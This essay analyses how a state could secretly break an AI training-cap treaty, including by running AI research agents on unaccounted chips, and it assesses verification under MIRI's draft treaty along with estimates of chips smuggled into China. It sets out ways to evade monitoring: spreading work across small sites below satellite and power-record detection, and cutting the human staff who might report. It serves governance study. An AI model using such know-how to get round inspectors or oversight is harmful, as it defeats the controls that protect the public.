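# Secret automated AI research on unaccounted chips as a way to break out of an AI treaty

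## Two ways to exceed an AI training cap in secret

An AI treaty with a training cap would limit how many arithmetic operations anyone may use to train a single AI model. Supporters of a cap argue that models have generally become more capable as developers used more computing to train them, and that some capabilities may be too dangerous to build before anyone knows how to control them. Researchers have drafted several such treaties, but none is in force. Inspectors could monitor only the chips they know about. A state with chips unknown to inspectors could use them to train a model that exceeds the cap. It could also use them to run AI models as researchers, to look for training methods so efficient that a small cluster could do the work of a large one. How many chips can go missing without undermining a treaty depends on which of these uses needs fewer chips.

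### What AI chips do

An AI chip is a processor that does huge numbers of multiplications and additions in parallel. To add up different chips, analysts usually convert them into equivalents of the H100, a chip from the American company Nvidia. One H100-equivalent (H100e) working for one day is a chip-day.

Training adjusts a model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, until the output is good. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) distinguishes two stages. In pretraining, the model learns from a large amount of text. Reinforcement learning then teaches it, among other things, to solve science problems and write code. The size of a training run is its total number of operations, or FLOP. At 30 percent of its peak speed, an H100 performs about 2.6 × 10^19 operations in a day, so a run of 10^26 FLOP takes roughly four million chip-days.

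Inference means running a finished model, as when a chatbot answers a question. Running one copy of a model takes few chips, while training spreads a single job over thousands. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) put the minimum at around ten chips per copy for some of the best models of that time, and suggested that groups of perhaps 128 would run them more efficiently.

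Experiments are trial training runs, mostly small, that test whether a new method works. They come before the final run, which produces the finished model. Partly because of experiments, the final run is a small part of a developer's budget. Denain and Wu (2026) estimated in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* that final runs took 9.6 percent of OpenAI's 2024 spending on computing for research and development. For two much smaller Chinese developers, Z.ai and MiniMax, the shares were 12.3 and 22.6 percent. The rest went to experiments and other work, such as generating artificial training data and training models that were never released.

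### Why a treaty would count chips, and why some escape the count

Nobody can see computing operations from outside a building, so the draft treaties track chips instead. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, think counting chips is practical because they are expensive and specialised, and frontier training needs thousands of them. Inspectors who know where the chips are and what each has been running can work out whether enough chip-days are unaccounted for to allow a violation. The proposed caps vary widely, and *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) lists outright bans that begin at thresholds from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP.

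*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides the work of checking such a cap into two tasks. Inspectors must confirm that declared chips do what their owners declare, and they must establish that nobody has undeclared ones. The second task is easier for new chips, because a handful of firms make nearly all of them and inspectors could follow each chip from the factory. Chips sold before the treaty are harder to track. Koopmanschap and Barten report that researchers using public information have traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to an owning company. Much of the remainder belongs to smaller firms that a determined search would probably find, which leaves on the order of a million chips unaccounted for. A government with access to sales records should do better. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* describes a proposed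 deal between the United States and China whose designers expect to find 98.5 percent of existing chips. If the stock were 20.2 million, the missing 1.5 percent would be about 300,000 chips.

Most unaccounted chips are presumably unidentified rather than hidden, doing ordinary commercial work for owners nobody has traced. But inspectors cannot rule out that some are hidden, so the distinction matters less for a treaty than it might seem.

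### The direct route and the research route

The direct route is to train a frontier model in secret with known methods. The project gathers enough chips, links them into one cluster, prepares the training data, and runs pretraining and then reinforcement learning. Engineers may still make some trial runs to avoid wasting the big one. The research group Epoch AI notes that people in the field often call these "derisking runs". The project lacks hardware, but it doesn't need to discover any new methods.

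The research route trades some of that hardware for ideas:

1. The project starts from a seed model, an existing AI model good enough at AI research to be useful.
2. It runs many copies of the seed model as research agents, which propose methods, write code and read results. This takes inference compute.
3. The agents test their proposals in trial training runs, and repeat the promising ones at larger sizes. This takes experiment compute.
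4. The project makes its final run with the best methods found, on a smaller cluster than the direct route would need.

Agents alternate between proposing and testing many times before the final run. The whole sequence can also repeat, with the new model as the seed for another round. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) points out that such a loop could be quick, because a developer can put an improved model to work on research almost at once, whereas getting better hardware means waiting for factories and construction.

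The seed model uses none of the project's training compute, because someone has already trained it. It could be a model that the state's own companies had in service when the treaty took effect, since a treaty that caps new training may well leave existing models running. It could also be an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download. Open-weight models trail the best models by some months. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* concluded that capabilities appearing at the frontier are likely to be widely available in less than a year. Withholding a seed model is therefore a weak safeguard, and the treaty's drafters have to assume that the project has one. Whether the route works depends on how good that model is at research.

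### What each route costs

Let C be the chip-days that a given model takes with known methods. Let I be the chip-days of inference for the research agents, X the chip-days of experiments, and E the algorithmic efficiency gain, the factor by which the new methods cut the operations needed for the same capability. Then:

Direct route: C

Research route: I + X + C/E

E measures the gain at the size of the final run. A method that looks ten times better in small trials but is only twice as good in the final run has an E of 2.

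Suppose, with made-up numbers, that training the model by known methods would take 1,000 chip-days. AI agents use 200 chip-days for inference and 300 for experiments, and find methods that cut the compute needed for training by a factor of ten. The final run then takes 100 chip-days and the whole project takes 600, which is 400 fewer than training the model directly. If the experiments instead take 400 chip-days and the methods only halve the training compute, the final run takes 500 and the total is 1,100, which is 100 more than training the model directly.

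Rearranging the formula shows that the research route saves chip-days only if I + X is less than C × (1 − 1/E). However good the methods, research can never save more than C, so a project that uses 1,000 chip-days on research to avoid a run of 1,000 cannot save any overall. Each further improvement in efficiency also saves less. In the example, raising E from 2 to 10 saves 400 chip-days, while raising it from 10 to 100 saves another 90. Beyond a gain of about ten, research accounts for nearly all of the chip-days used.

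The budgets that Denain and Wu estimated give a rough sense of how demanding this condition is. If a secret project divided its computing as OpenAI did in 2024, it would use about ten times as much in total as in its final run, and it would need an E above ten just to break even. With MiniMax's division, it would need an E a little over four. The comparison is crude and probably makes the research route look harder than it is. The shares measure money instead of operations, and those companies were paying for much besides the search for more efficient training. Still, a project that budgeted only for its final run would leave out what has been the larger part of these companies' spending.

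Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* found that the training compute needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of around six each year. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) uses an older estimate of about three. At these rates, an E of ten equals about 1.3 to 2.1 years of ordinary progress. However, that progress came from an entire industry, with experiment budgets that a secret project could not match. Wherever open research continues, its published results also lower C over time for everyone, including projects that take the direct route.

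Research could still be the better route for two reasons. First, the project can reuse the methods it develops in every later run. In the example above where research loses, training a second model of the same size would bring the total to 2,000 chip-days for the direct route and 1,600 for the research route. Second, the treaty caps operations rather than capability, so if E is large enough, the final run may fall below the cap and still produce a model that the cap was meant to prevent. The treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues restricts research as well as training for this reason.

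Experiments are the harder of the two research terms to predict. Chan and colleagues estimate that once models match experts at AI research, a single frontier developer's compute could sustain the equivalent of millions of top human researchers, if the models take about as much compute to run as today's. On that estimate, even a much smaller stock of chips would supply a lot of research labour. It is unsettled whether that labour would be useful without large experiments, and Chan and colleagues call for data on how companies divide their compute between labour and experiments. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes compute allocation as one of three figures that developers should publish.

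### Chip-days and linked chips

Total chip-days are one measure of what a secret project needs. The other is the largest number of chips that it must link together at one time. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* warns that "compute" is an ambiguous word, and here the ambiguity changes the answer. Say the final run must finish in ten days:

| | Total chip-days | Chips linked for the final run |
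|---|---|---|
| Direct route | 1,000 | 100 |
| Research route, E = 10 | 600 | 10 |
| Research route, E = 2 | 1,100 | 50 |

In the last row, the research route uses more total chip-days than the direct run but needs only half as many linked chips. A state with many scattered chips and no large secret site might therefore choose it. The difference in linked chips depends partly on the deadline, since fifty chips could also complete the direct run in twenty days. It also depends on how many linked chips the experiments need. If the agents could confirm a method only by trying it on 80 linked chips, the research route would need 80, even if its final run needed fewer.

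Linked chips are treated separately because of the traffic between them. When developers split a training run in the usual way, each group of chips processes its own share of the data, then exchanges corrections to the weights with the other groups before continuing. Scher and Thiergart calculated this traffic for Llama 3.1 405B, a model with 405 billion weights. Each group of 128 H100s had to send and receive 131 gigabytes every second. For the same group running the model for inference, they estimated the incoming text at about 85 kilobytes a second, about 1.5 million times less.

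Running research agents is inference. The agents take in and produce text and code, so groups of chips in a hundred different places can each run their own agents and share findings over an ordinary connection. Small experiments also fit within one group. Only the final training run and experiments close to it in size normally need a tightly connected cluster.

That requirement is loosening. Several frontier models have already used more than one data centre, according to *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025), though over connections far better than a household's. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) reports that Google trained a model of 12 billion weights across four regions of the United States, with links of 2 to 5 gigabits per second. But splitting a run makes training less efficient. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) cites results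 in which going from one group of chips to eight had the same effect as cutting the training compute by a factor of 1.5. It also found that the largest models trained over the internet had used about 1,000 times less compute than frontier models. A project can therefore partly make up for having fewer linked chips by using more chip-days.

### Matching the permitted frontier and passing it

C, X and E also depend on what the project is meant to build. The state may want to match the permitted frontier, which is the best capability the treaty allows, perhaps because it has no such model of its own or wants one that inspectors do not supervise. Or it may want to exceed that frontier and have a capability nobody else has.

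Matching existing models is easier because the project's researchers know the goal is achievable and can learn from publications and from those models' behaviour which ideas are worth trying. Denain and Wu reason that companies behind the frontier should therefore need fewer experiments and put a larger share of their computing into final runs. MiniMax's share of 22.6 percent fits this prediction. Z.ai's 12.3 percent, which is close to OpenAI's figure, does not, and Denain and Wu consider three companies too few to settle the question.

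A project trying to pass the frontier has no such guide. It cannot be sure how large C is, because nobody has trained such a model, and it must spend its own compute on experiments that fail. It may also need to run larger experiments, if methods that work in small trials stop working at greater scale.

The seed model affects this choice. A state that already has a model at the permitted frontier gains little by building another, so the research route is worthwhile for that state only as a way to surpass the frontier. Surpassing it is also the breakout that a cap is meant to prevent. Companies that caught up cheaply are a poor guide to the cost of surpassing the frontier, because they could copy what others had already paid to discover.

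## A draft treaty that restricts research as well as training

In November 2025, Aaron Scher, David Abecassis, Peter Barnett and Brian Abeyta of the Technical Governance Team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published a draft treaty that would restrict AI research as well as training. MIRI thinks that superintelligence built with present methods would most likely end in catastrophe, and the treaty would halt progress towards it, possibly for decades. The United States and China would lead the treaty through an Executive Council in which each has a veto, and a technical body would coordinate inspections and keep the definitions up to date.

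### Limits on training and on chip clusters

Scher and colleagues propose these limits, which they describe as best guesses for negotiators to revise:

| Activity | Rule |
|---|---|
| Training run above 10^24 FLOP | Banned |
| Further training of a pre-treaty model, above 10^23 FLOP | Banned |
| Any other training run above 10^22 FLOP | Needs approval from US and Chinese inspectors, and may use only listed methods |
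| Training run below 10^22 FLOP | Needs no report or approval |
| Chip cluster above 16 H100e | Must be in a declared and monitored facility |
| Chip cluster of 16 H100e or less | May stay outside monitored facilities |

The draft treaty sets a separate limit for pre-treaty models because developers had trained between 50 and 100 models above 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025 and had released the weights of many of them. No treaty could recall the released copies, but it can limit how far anyone openly improves these models, including a state improving its seed model.

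These limits are low enough that the treaty would have banned DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in August 2025, which took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train. The drafters would rather limit what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training it, so they limit the number of operations used in training. They set the ban below the level at which they expect 2025 methods to produce dangerous models, partly in case methods improve. Models trained with around 10^22 FLOP have so far seemed harmless.

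The drafters set the cluster limit to fit the training limits. They calculate that sixteen H100s would take 7.3 days to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24. They assume efficient low-precision arithmetic, so each chip runs more than three times as fast as in the earlier estimate of 2.6 × 10^19 operations a day. An undeclared cluster of this size could therefore do the training that the treaty does not restrict, but would be impractically slow at the training it bans. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and MIRI's *Summary* of the treaty compares them to the cluster of a well-funded university lab.

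A lower limit would be safer but harder to enforce. The drafters expect inspectors to find clusters of 10,000 chips fairly easily, are unsure about 1,000, and think anything below 100 may be quite difficult. They already doubt that a limit of 16 can be enforced, yet say it might have to fall to 8. The limit was 8 a few months earlier, when Scher (2025) presented the plan in the talk *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*

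Small clusters are also more dangerous if someone can link them. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of its recent workshop papers reports Robi Rahman's finding that developers could exceed 10^26 FLOP with less than $4 billion of hardware, all in units too small to trigger monitoring. The treaty counts chips that work together as one cluster, so such a setup would be illegal, but inspectors would still have to discover it.

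### What the research article restricts

A fixed cap on operations becomes less effective as training methods improve. The drafters use the older estimate that training efficiency triples each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10^24 FLOP today would take 10^22 in a little over four years, and anyone could then train it without telling an inspector. At the sixfold rate Epoch AI found, the same drop would take about two and a half years. The technical body could keep lowering the limits to compensate. But even at the threefold rate, the sixteen-chip limit would have to fall to one chip within about two and a half years, and inspectors would soon have to monitor home computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that this is possible and think it would be wrong in any case.

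They also worry about sudden jumps in efficiency. They cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the necessary operations by a factor of 7.2 on its own. A secret project whose methods reached an E of 100 could stay within every limit on training and chips, violating only the treaty's restriction on research.

Article VIII restricts research into training methods that would significantly raise the capabilities of general-purpose AI towards superintelligence, or dramatically reduce the compute needed to develop it. It also covers research into better AI chip designs, better ways of making chips, and decentralised training that would allow such development outside monitored facilities. The technical body would sort this research into "controlled" work, which may continue under monitoring, and "banned" work. States may not do, fund, host, teach or publish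 banned research, or allow it on their territory. Work on particular applications, such as drug discovery or medical diagnosis, stays legal as long as it doesn't advance general capabilities.

Much depends on how officials interpret "dramatically", because efficiency gains often come in small pieces. Ten improvements of 26 percent each multiply to a factor of ten. The version of the treaty on If Anyone Builds It, the website of a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI, has broader wording. It restricts any improvement in frontier methods that makes AI more capable or makes its development, deployment or use more efficient. It also restricts all AI research outside machine learning. This wording would cover the small gains, along with a great deal of work unrelated to superintelligence.

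### Whether the ban reaches research agents

The treaty lets people keep running existing models. At declared sites, inspectors check that the chips are doing this and not training new models. Elsewhere, clusters of up to sixteen chips can run models without routine checks.

It seems fairly clear that Article VIII covers research done by an existing model acting as an agent, because the article applies whoever or whatever does the research. A state that sets agents to look for far more efficient training methods is doing banned research, even if the model is legal, the chips are declared and every experiment stays below 10^22 FLOP. The same agents could legally use the same chips to fix payroll software, so an inspector would have to know what the agents were working on, which the treaty's main checks on chips do not show.

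Scher and colleagues recognised the problem, writing that inspectors can much more easily verify that nobody is creating a new AI than that an existing one is not doing dangerous work. They could leave the harder task mostly open because, in August 2025, existing models did not obviously seem capable enough for it to matter. That assumption is now harder to defend. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) expects AI systems to be doing a substantial share of AI research, perhaps all of it, by the time any treaty takes effect.

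Inspectors would have several partial methods for monitoring declared chips. They could limit the bandwidth between groups of chips, which would hamper large training runs but barely affect research agents. They could also check how heavily the chips are being used. MIRI describes a classifier, built by Rahman and Sabiha Tajdari, that recognises training from signs such as memory use and power consumption. It might reveal the agents' experiments, but the treaty allows small training runs, so inspectors would still need to find out what each run was for.

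The remaining option is to read the work itself. Scher suggests doing this with automated classifiers that check every prompt, tool call and output on declared chips for signs of restricted research. Many AI companies already screen for other prohibited uses in this way. But users might disguise their requests, and proving to a foreign inspector that the screening covers everything would be much harder than doing the screening. Naci Cankaya showed that an inspector who knows the details of an operator's setup can reproduce a model's output exactly. This could help with the proof, because the inspector can check the operator's records by re-running them. Inspectors would still need a way to judge whether accurate records describe banned research.

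A treaty could instead allow only models that are bad at AI research. Scher gives the example of limiting code to 5 percent of a model's training data and requiring a low score on tests of AI research. But evaluators cannot yet determine the upper limit of what a model can do, and the rule would come too late for capable models whose weights are already public.

The most useful check may be code review for declared runs above 10^22 FLOP, which does not require monitoring the agents. Inspectors would reject any method that is not on an approved list. If a project discovered a better method in secret, it could not openly use it on the large declared clusters, so its final run would have to fit on unaccounted chips or stay below 10^22 FLOP.

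### Whether states would cheat

A common objection is that states would sign the treaty and then break it. In the 2025 talk, Scher described a scenario in which the United States and China each set some chips aside before the inspectors arrive and recruit a few of their best scientists for a secret project. The drafters' answer is to combine chip tracking, inspections, whistleblowers and intelligence, backed by sanctions and, as a last resort, military force. They expect some cheating to escape notice, but not enough to sustain a serious project. They also think that leaders who believed superintelligence could kill everyone would accept very intrusive checks. Their answer is more convincing for a project staffed by people than for one staffed by AI agents.

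Automated research weakens chip tracking less than it weakens the treaty's other measures. Once AI systems are good enough at research, Scher writes, "only compute is needed", which makes finding the chips more important than before. But tracking would be slow for small clusters, where it matters most. Scher and colleagues plan to register clusters above 10,000 chips on the first day, those above 1,000 by day 10 and those above 100 by day 100. The rest would take two years. Satellite images and electricity records work well for the biggest sites but are little or no help with clusters of 100 chips, where inspectors would depend on sales records, searches and informants. AI agents don't need to be in one place, so the methods that find big sites are less likely to find a research project than a frontier training run.

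Inspectors who enter a data centre will know at once what it is, whether people or agents do the research there, but they first have to get in. A country that suspects another can request a challenge inspection, which requires the host to open the site within 24 hours. But the request needs the unanimous approval of the Executive Council, which at first consists only of the United States and China, so each could block an inspection of its own territory. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which the drafters used as their model, gives the inspected state no right of refusal, although no state has ever requested a challenge inspection under it. The veto is a strange weakness in a treaty designed for two powers that do not trust each other, even though using it would look suspicious and the treaty allows countries to take protective action on credible evidence without waiting for the Council.

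Agents would affect whistleblowing most, because they could let a secret project run with fewer people. The treaty would protect people who report violations and offer asylum to them and their families. Scher would consider paying them too, and points to the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which has paid whistleblowers more than $2 billion since 2010. Suppose, for illustration, that each person who knows about a secret project has a 1 percent chance of reporting it in a given year, independently of the others. The chance of at least one report that year is then 95 percent if 300 people know and 18 percent if 20 do. Real chances are not independent, since a state would choose its staff for loyalty and frighten all of them at once, but a smaller staff still means fewer people who might report.

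Even if AI agents replaced most of the researchers who might expose a secret project, people would still have to obtain, install and cool the chips. Scher and colleagues count hardware vendors and cooling technicians among those who could reveal a hidden site. A technician wouldn't need to know what the chips were computing, because an undeclared cluster above the limit is already a violation. Small clusters need fewer technicians, so whistleblowers are less likely to expose them.

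The treaty's other checks depend even more on research needing human staff. Inspectors would interview AI researchers, track where they work and place auditors in their organisations. This is feasible because experts are scarce. The drafters estimate that leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. If several of those few hundred disappeared from public work, other governments might notice. A project that needed only a handful of them would be much harder to notice. Criminal penalties also work by deterring people from taking part. Scher guesses that they would reduce effort on frontier AI research to between 1 and 10 percent of its earlier level, but calls the figure speculative. The penalties would probably not deter a government from using AI agents that it runs itself.

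Intelligence agencies could still trace purchases and intercept officials' communications, but with fewer researchers involved, they would have less chance of noticing recruitment or overhearing conversations. Scher nevertheless expects intelligence and whistleblowers to be the best ways to find covert projects, and considers secret data centres the hardest problem. Scher sees one advantage in automated research, because closely monitoring AI systems raises fewer legal and moral objections than closely monitoring people, but inspectors can only monitor agents on chips they have found.

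### Capping training and leaving research free

Given these difficulties, a treaty might cap training but leave research unrestricted. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, assumes such a cap to study how the treaty should end. Finke accepts that the cap would not pause AI development, because data and algorithms would keep improving.

A cap on training alone is easier to enforce, because chips are physical objects and operations can be counted. Deciding whether an idea brings superintelligence closer takes judgement, and two rival governments may judge differently. In the talk, Scher called verifying the research ban one of the plan's weak points.

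A cap also leaves scientists free to do research, whereas Scher acknowledges that a default ban on research would run into the free-speech protections of the US constitution. The nearest American precedent is the Atomic Energy Act, under which some information about nuclear weapons is secret from the moment anyone thinks of it. After more than 70 years, it is still unclear whether that is constitutional. Scher also warns that governments could abuse the tools for monitoring researchers, using them for political repression or to suppress legitimate work.

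Restricting research also has more drawbacks. It would stop improvements that make permitted AI cheaper to run, and it would apply to chip designers and manufacturers who have never trained a model. Finke adds that governments want to keep the freedom to change course and are more likely to violate an agreement that leaves them too little of it.

The argument for restricting research is that under a training cap alone, a state could run its agents and experiments legally on declared chips and would need unaccounted chips only for the final run. In the earlier example with a tenfold gain, the research takes 500 chip-days and the final run 100. If the treaty restricts research and the restriction holds on declared chips, the project needs 600 unaccounted chip-days. Under a cap alone it needs 100, or none if the new methods bring the final run below the cap. Open research would also keep giving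 the project better methods. Restricting research therefore has some value even if inspectors cannot enforce the restriction on hidden chips, because a cheating state would have to do its research there.

Scher and colleagues also dispute that a cap alone is less intrusive in the long run. If methods keep improving, governments will eventually have to monitor ordinary computers or give up on the cap, so restricting a few thousand specialists now may be less intrusive. That argument is strongest while people still do most of the research. A ban imposed after capable agents had spread would restrict human scientists just as much but prevent less research. This is one reason the drafters want a halt before anyone builds AI that can automate the work.

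## How many chips are already unaccounted for

A treaty's tolerance for unaccounted chips is meaningful only when compared with the number that inspectors are likely to miss, whether or not the treaty restricts research. No AI treaty has been in force, so the closest evidence comes from US export controls. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, but smugglers have still taken large numbers there.

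### Smuggled chips in China

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates the smuggled stock at 660,000 H100e by the end of 2025, with a 90 percent interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate is about 3 percent of the world's AI computing capacity and a third of China's. A single cluster of that size could complete a 10^26 FLOP training run in about six days.

Epoch AI combined two estimates. One, the diversion estimate, counts chips leaving the legal supply chain outside China. It starts from indictments and press investigations that together describe about 282,000 H100e. Two cases make up almost 90 percent of that. In the larger case, US prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of servers, about 141,000 H100e, to China through a front company. In the other, Nvidia audited Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, and could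 not find about 50,000 chips, equivalent to about 111,000 H100e. Epoch AI lowers the total because some allegations may be false and some chips may never have reached China, then raises it to account for undetected smuggling, arriving at about 530,000 H100e.

The resale estimate covers the market inside China, where selling these chips is legal. Epoch AI multiplies the number of distributors by the number of chips each one sells. Reporters counted between 70 and 100 distributors in 2024, but sales per distributor are much less certain, and Epoch AI generally uses a range of about 200 to 12,000 chips per year. After adjusting for chips that bypass these distributors, Epoch AI estimates a total of about 700,000 H100e.

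The final figure is a weighted average that leans towards the diversion estimate, because specific cases support that estimate. Its interval is narrower than either estimate's own, partly because averaging tends to cancel out random errors in separate estimates, though not errors they share. Some cases appear in both sets of evidence, and others may overlap without anyone knowing, so the real uncertainty may be somewhat wider than the interval.

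The biggest unknown is how much smuggling goes undetected. Epoch AI assumes that investigators and journalists have detected about a quarter of it, which would make the total number of smuggled chips four times the known number. If they have detected only 10 percent, the total would be ten times the known number. Nobody has measured the detection rate for chips, so Epoch AI based its assumption partly on the rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud.

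Other estimates are similar. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers took 140,000 chips to China in 2024, with a range from 20,000 to 800,000. Aqib Zakaria, an analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk, put the total at 452,000 H100e through 2025. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because Zakaria started from the CNAS figure and Epoch AI used part of the CNAS method. CNAS (2025) also made a more independent check using sellers' listings. It found 132 listings on three Chinese online marketplaces, which implied a stock of around 100,000 H100s in December 2024, though it called the data patchy and probably unreliable.

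### Evidence since April 2026

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, long maintained that there was no evidence of smuggling. *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026) reports that he told the Senate Banking Committee the opposite on December 3, 2026. In his written *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), Huang added that "no company alone can stop smuggling". He did not say how many chips had been diverted. McGuire (2026), in *After Jensen Huang’s Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, considers that count the most important thing the hearings could have produced.

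Trade statistics suggest that large numbers of chips are smuggled into China. *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* (Juniewicz) reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. At the prices in the Supermicro case, the $3.2 billion difference would buy about 180,000 H100e. Some of the difference may be ordinary servers, and some may be chips that also appear in Epoch AI's list of cases.

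Nanos, Patel and Sherman's *No Red Flags* (2026) gives a higher total. Their firm, SemiAnalysis, calculates that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have ended up in China. At roughly one kilowatt per H100e, that is 1.5 million H100e, near the top of Epoch AI's range, although it presumably includes chips that arrived in 2026. SemiAnalysis sells the data behind this figure and has published only some of it. The published data show that servers reaching China from Indonesia and Malaysia cost $350,000 to $450,000 each on average, far more than ordinary servers.

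Nvidia's later account of Megaspeed, if correct, would lower the estimate. *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026) reports that Nvidia visited more warehouses and then said it had identified "substantially" all of the missing chips. Removing those chips would cut the total computing power in Epoch AI's list of cases by about 40 percent. The median would probably fall by less, because Epoch AI had already allowed for the possibility that none of them went to China. But Nvidia has not said how many chips it found in those warehouses, and two of the eight data centre operators it claimed to have visited said they did not have Megaspeed's servers. Megaspeed denies smuggling.

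Epoch AI's range still looks reasonable for the end of 2025. The stock is probably larger now, since Epoch AI estimates that smuggling tripled between 2024 and 2025, from 159,000 H100e to 480,000. The stock may grow more slowly now, because in November 2026 the United States began to require licences for AI chip exports to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia.

### Chips with no known owner

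Smuggled chips are a small share of the chips that outsiders cannot trace to an owner. Koopmanschap and Barten use a world stock of 20.2 million frontier AI chips, taken from Epoch AI's data for the end of 2025. This figure seems to be in H100-equivalents (H100e), because Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts Google's 5 million H100e at about a quarter of the world total. Researchers could not trace 4.5 million of these chips to a particular company. Of those, Chinese buyers hold 1.12 million that they acquired legally, and a mix of smaller and unknown owners holds 3.36 million.

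Far fewer chips have a known location. Epoch AI's catalogue of large data centres covers 15 percent of the stock, or about 3 million chips. Epoch's researchers looked only for the biggest sites, using permits, company documents and satellite images, so a broader search would locate more.

Neither the missing 85 percent nor the 4.5 million chips without a named owner is an estimate of hidden chips. Epoch AI works from earnings reports, analysts' estimates and press coverage, without access to private sales records. Its "other" category therefore includes some very visible owners, such as the US national laboratories, businesses that run their own AI, and CoreWeave, a cloud company with 850 megawatts of data centres. A treaty inspector with Nvidia's delivery records and CoreWeave's inventory could account for CoreWeave's chips without a search.

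Even smuggled chips may be easy to find from inside the country that has them. Grunewald cites Chinese financing filings in which Moonshot AI, the developer of the Kimi models, rents banned Nvidia servers in China. Moonshot AI disputes the filings. If they are accurate, chips that got past American export officials were still recorded in Chinese paperwork, and a treaty that gave inspectors access to that paperwork would let them count those chips.

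Public data can also understate the number of hidden chips. Megaspeed was known to own at least 136,000 chips, but Nvidia's first audit found only 86,000. Even when a sales record shows who bought a chip, an inspector still has to match that chip to a machine.

The totals are also out of date. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* found that the world's AI computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year. If growth has kept that pace since the end of 2025, the stock is now a little over 50 million H100e. Plan A's estimate that inspectors would miss 1.5 percent would then amount to nearly 800,000 H100e, up from about 300,000. Inspectors will have more chips to find if a treaty is signed later, unless governments start keeping better records first.

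### Why small sites are harder to detect

Where records fail, inspectors have to look for the building. Chips turn the electricity they use into heat, so a large cluster needs a large power supply and large cooling equipment. Koopmanschap and Barten describe what remains visible at three sizes:

| Cluster | Power | Cooling | Data centres at least this large, worldwide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100e | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | 335 to 1,325 |
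| 1,000 H100e | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers, as on hospitals and hotels | Between about 1,325 and 30,000 |
| 100 H100e | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air conditioning | 10,000 to 30,000 |

Satellites can pick out the largest of these clusters because they have far more cooling equipment than is usual for buildings of their size. A cluster of 10,000 H100e fits into about 2,000 square metres, and only 3 percent of US commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower. A cluster of 100 H100e fits into a shipping container and looks unremarkable from the air.

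Joshua Clymer built a classifier that searches satellite images for data centres. It recognised every test site above 10 megawatts and missed all four below, the largest of which drew 3.2 megawatts. Four sites are a very small sample, and Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their detection limit of about 10,000 H100e depends on this one open study. Intelligence agencies may be able to detect smaller sites, but the limit assumes that nobody is trying to hide them. Koopmanschap and Barten think inspectors could not rule out clusters of 10,000 to 100,000 H100e if a state were hiding them, though a cluster at the top of that range would be difficult to conceal.

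Electricity records have a similar limit. A constant load of 10 megawatts could come from a data centre, a smelter, a paper mill or a cryptocurrency mine, but there are few enough such customers that inspectors could plausibly check them all. Checking them all would be much harder at 0.1 megawatts, because the United States alone has millions of businesses with comparable loads.

Koopmanschap and Barten expect tracking new chips from the factory to keep working as treaty limits fall, because it does not depend on the size of the building that houses them. They expect the search for hidden sites to fail first. Inspectors depend on old records for chips already sold, and small sites leave fewer of these records because they employ fewer people and attract less attention.

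### One large site or many small ones

The direct route normally needs one large site, or a few with very good connections between them. A site with 100,000 H100e would draw about 100 megawatts, and demand on that scale is hard to overlook, even from records alone. Grunewald gives an example from the Supermicro case, where the servers that a Bangkok company reportedly received would have needed over 100 megawatts of data centre capacity, while all of Thailand has only a few hundred. This mismatch, which could be noticed without finding the servers, suggests that many of them went elsewhere.

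Research agents could run on the same 100,000 H100e split across a thousand sites of 100 chips each, and a physical search would probably find none of the sites. The project would still need larger sites for its biggest experiments and its final run, but if the new methods worked well, even those might be smaller than the 10,000 H100e at which satellites become useful for finding them.

This is an advantage for the research route, but spreading chips out doesn't hide how they were bought. Epoch AI's cases come from indictments and reporting about buyers and sellers, and a purchase of 100,000 chips leaves much the same evidence wherever the chips end up. Using more sites also creates more chances of discovery. If each of a thousand sites independently had a 0.1 percent chance of exposure in a year, inspectors would have a 63 percent chance of finding at least one. One discovery may lead to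 more, since Epoch AI points out that catching a repeat smuggler also reveals earlier shipments.

### What an audited treaty might leave

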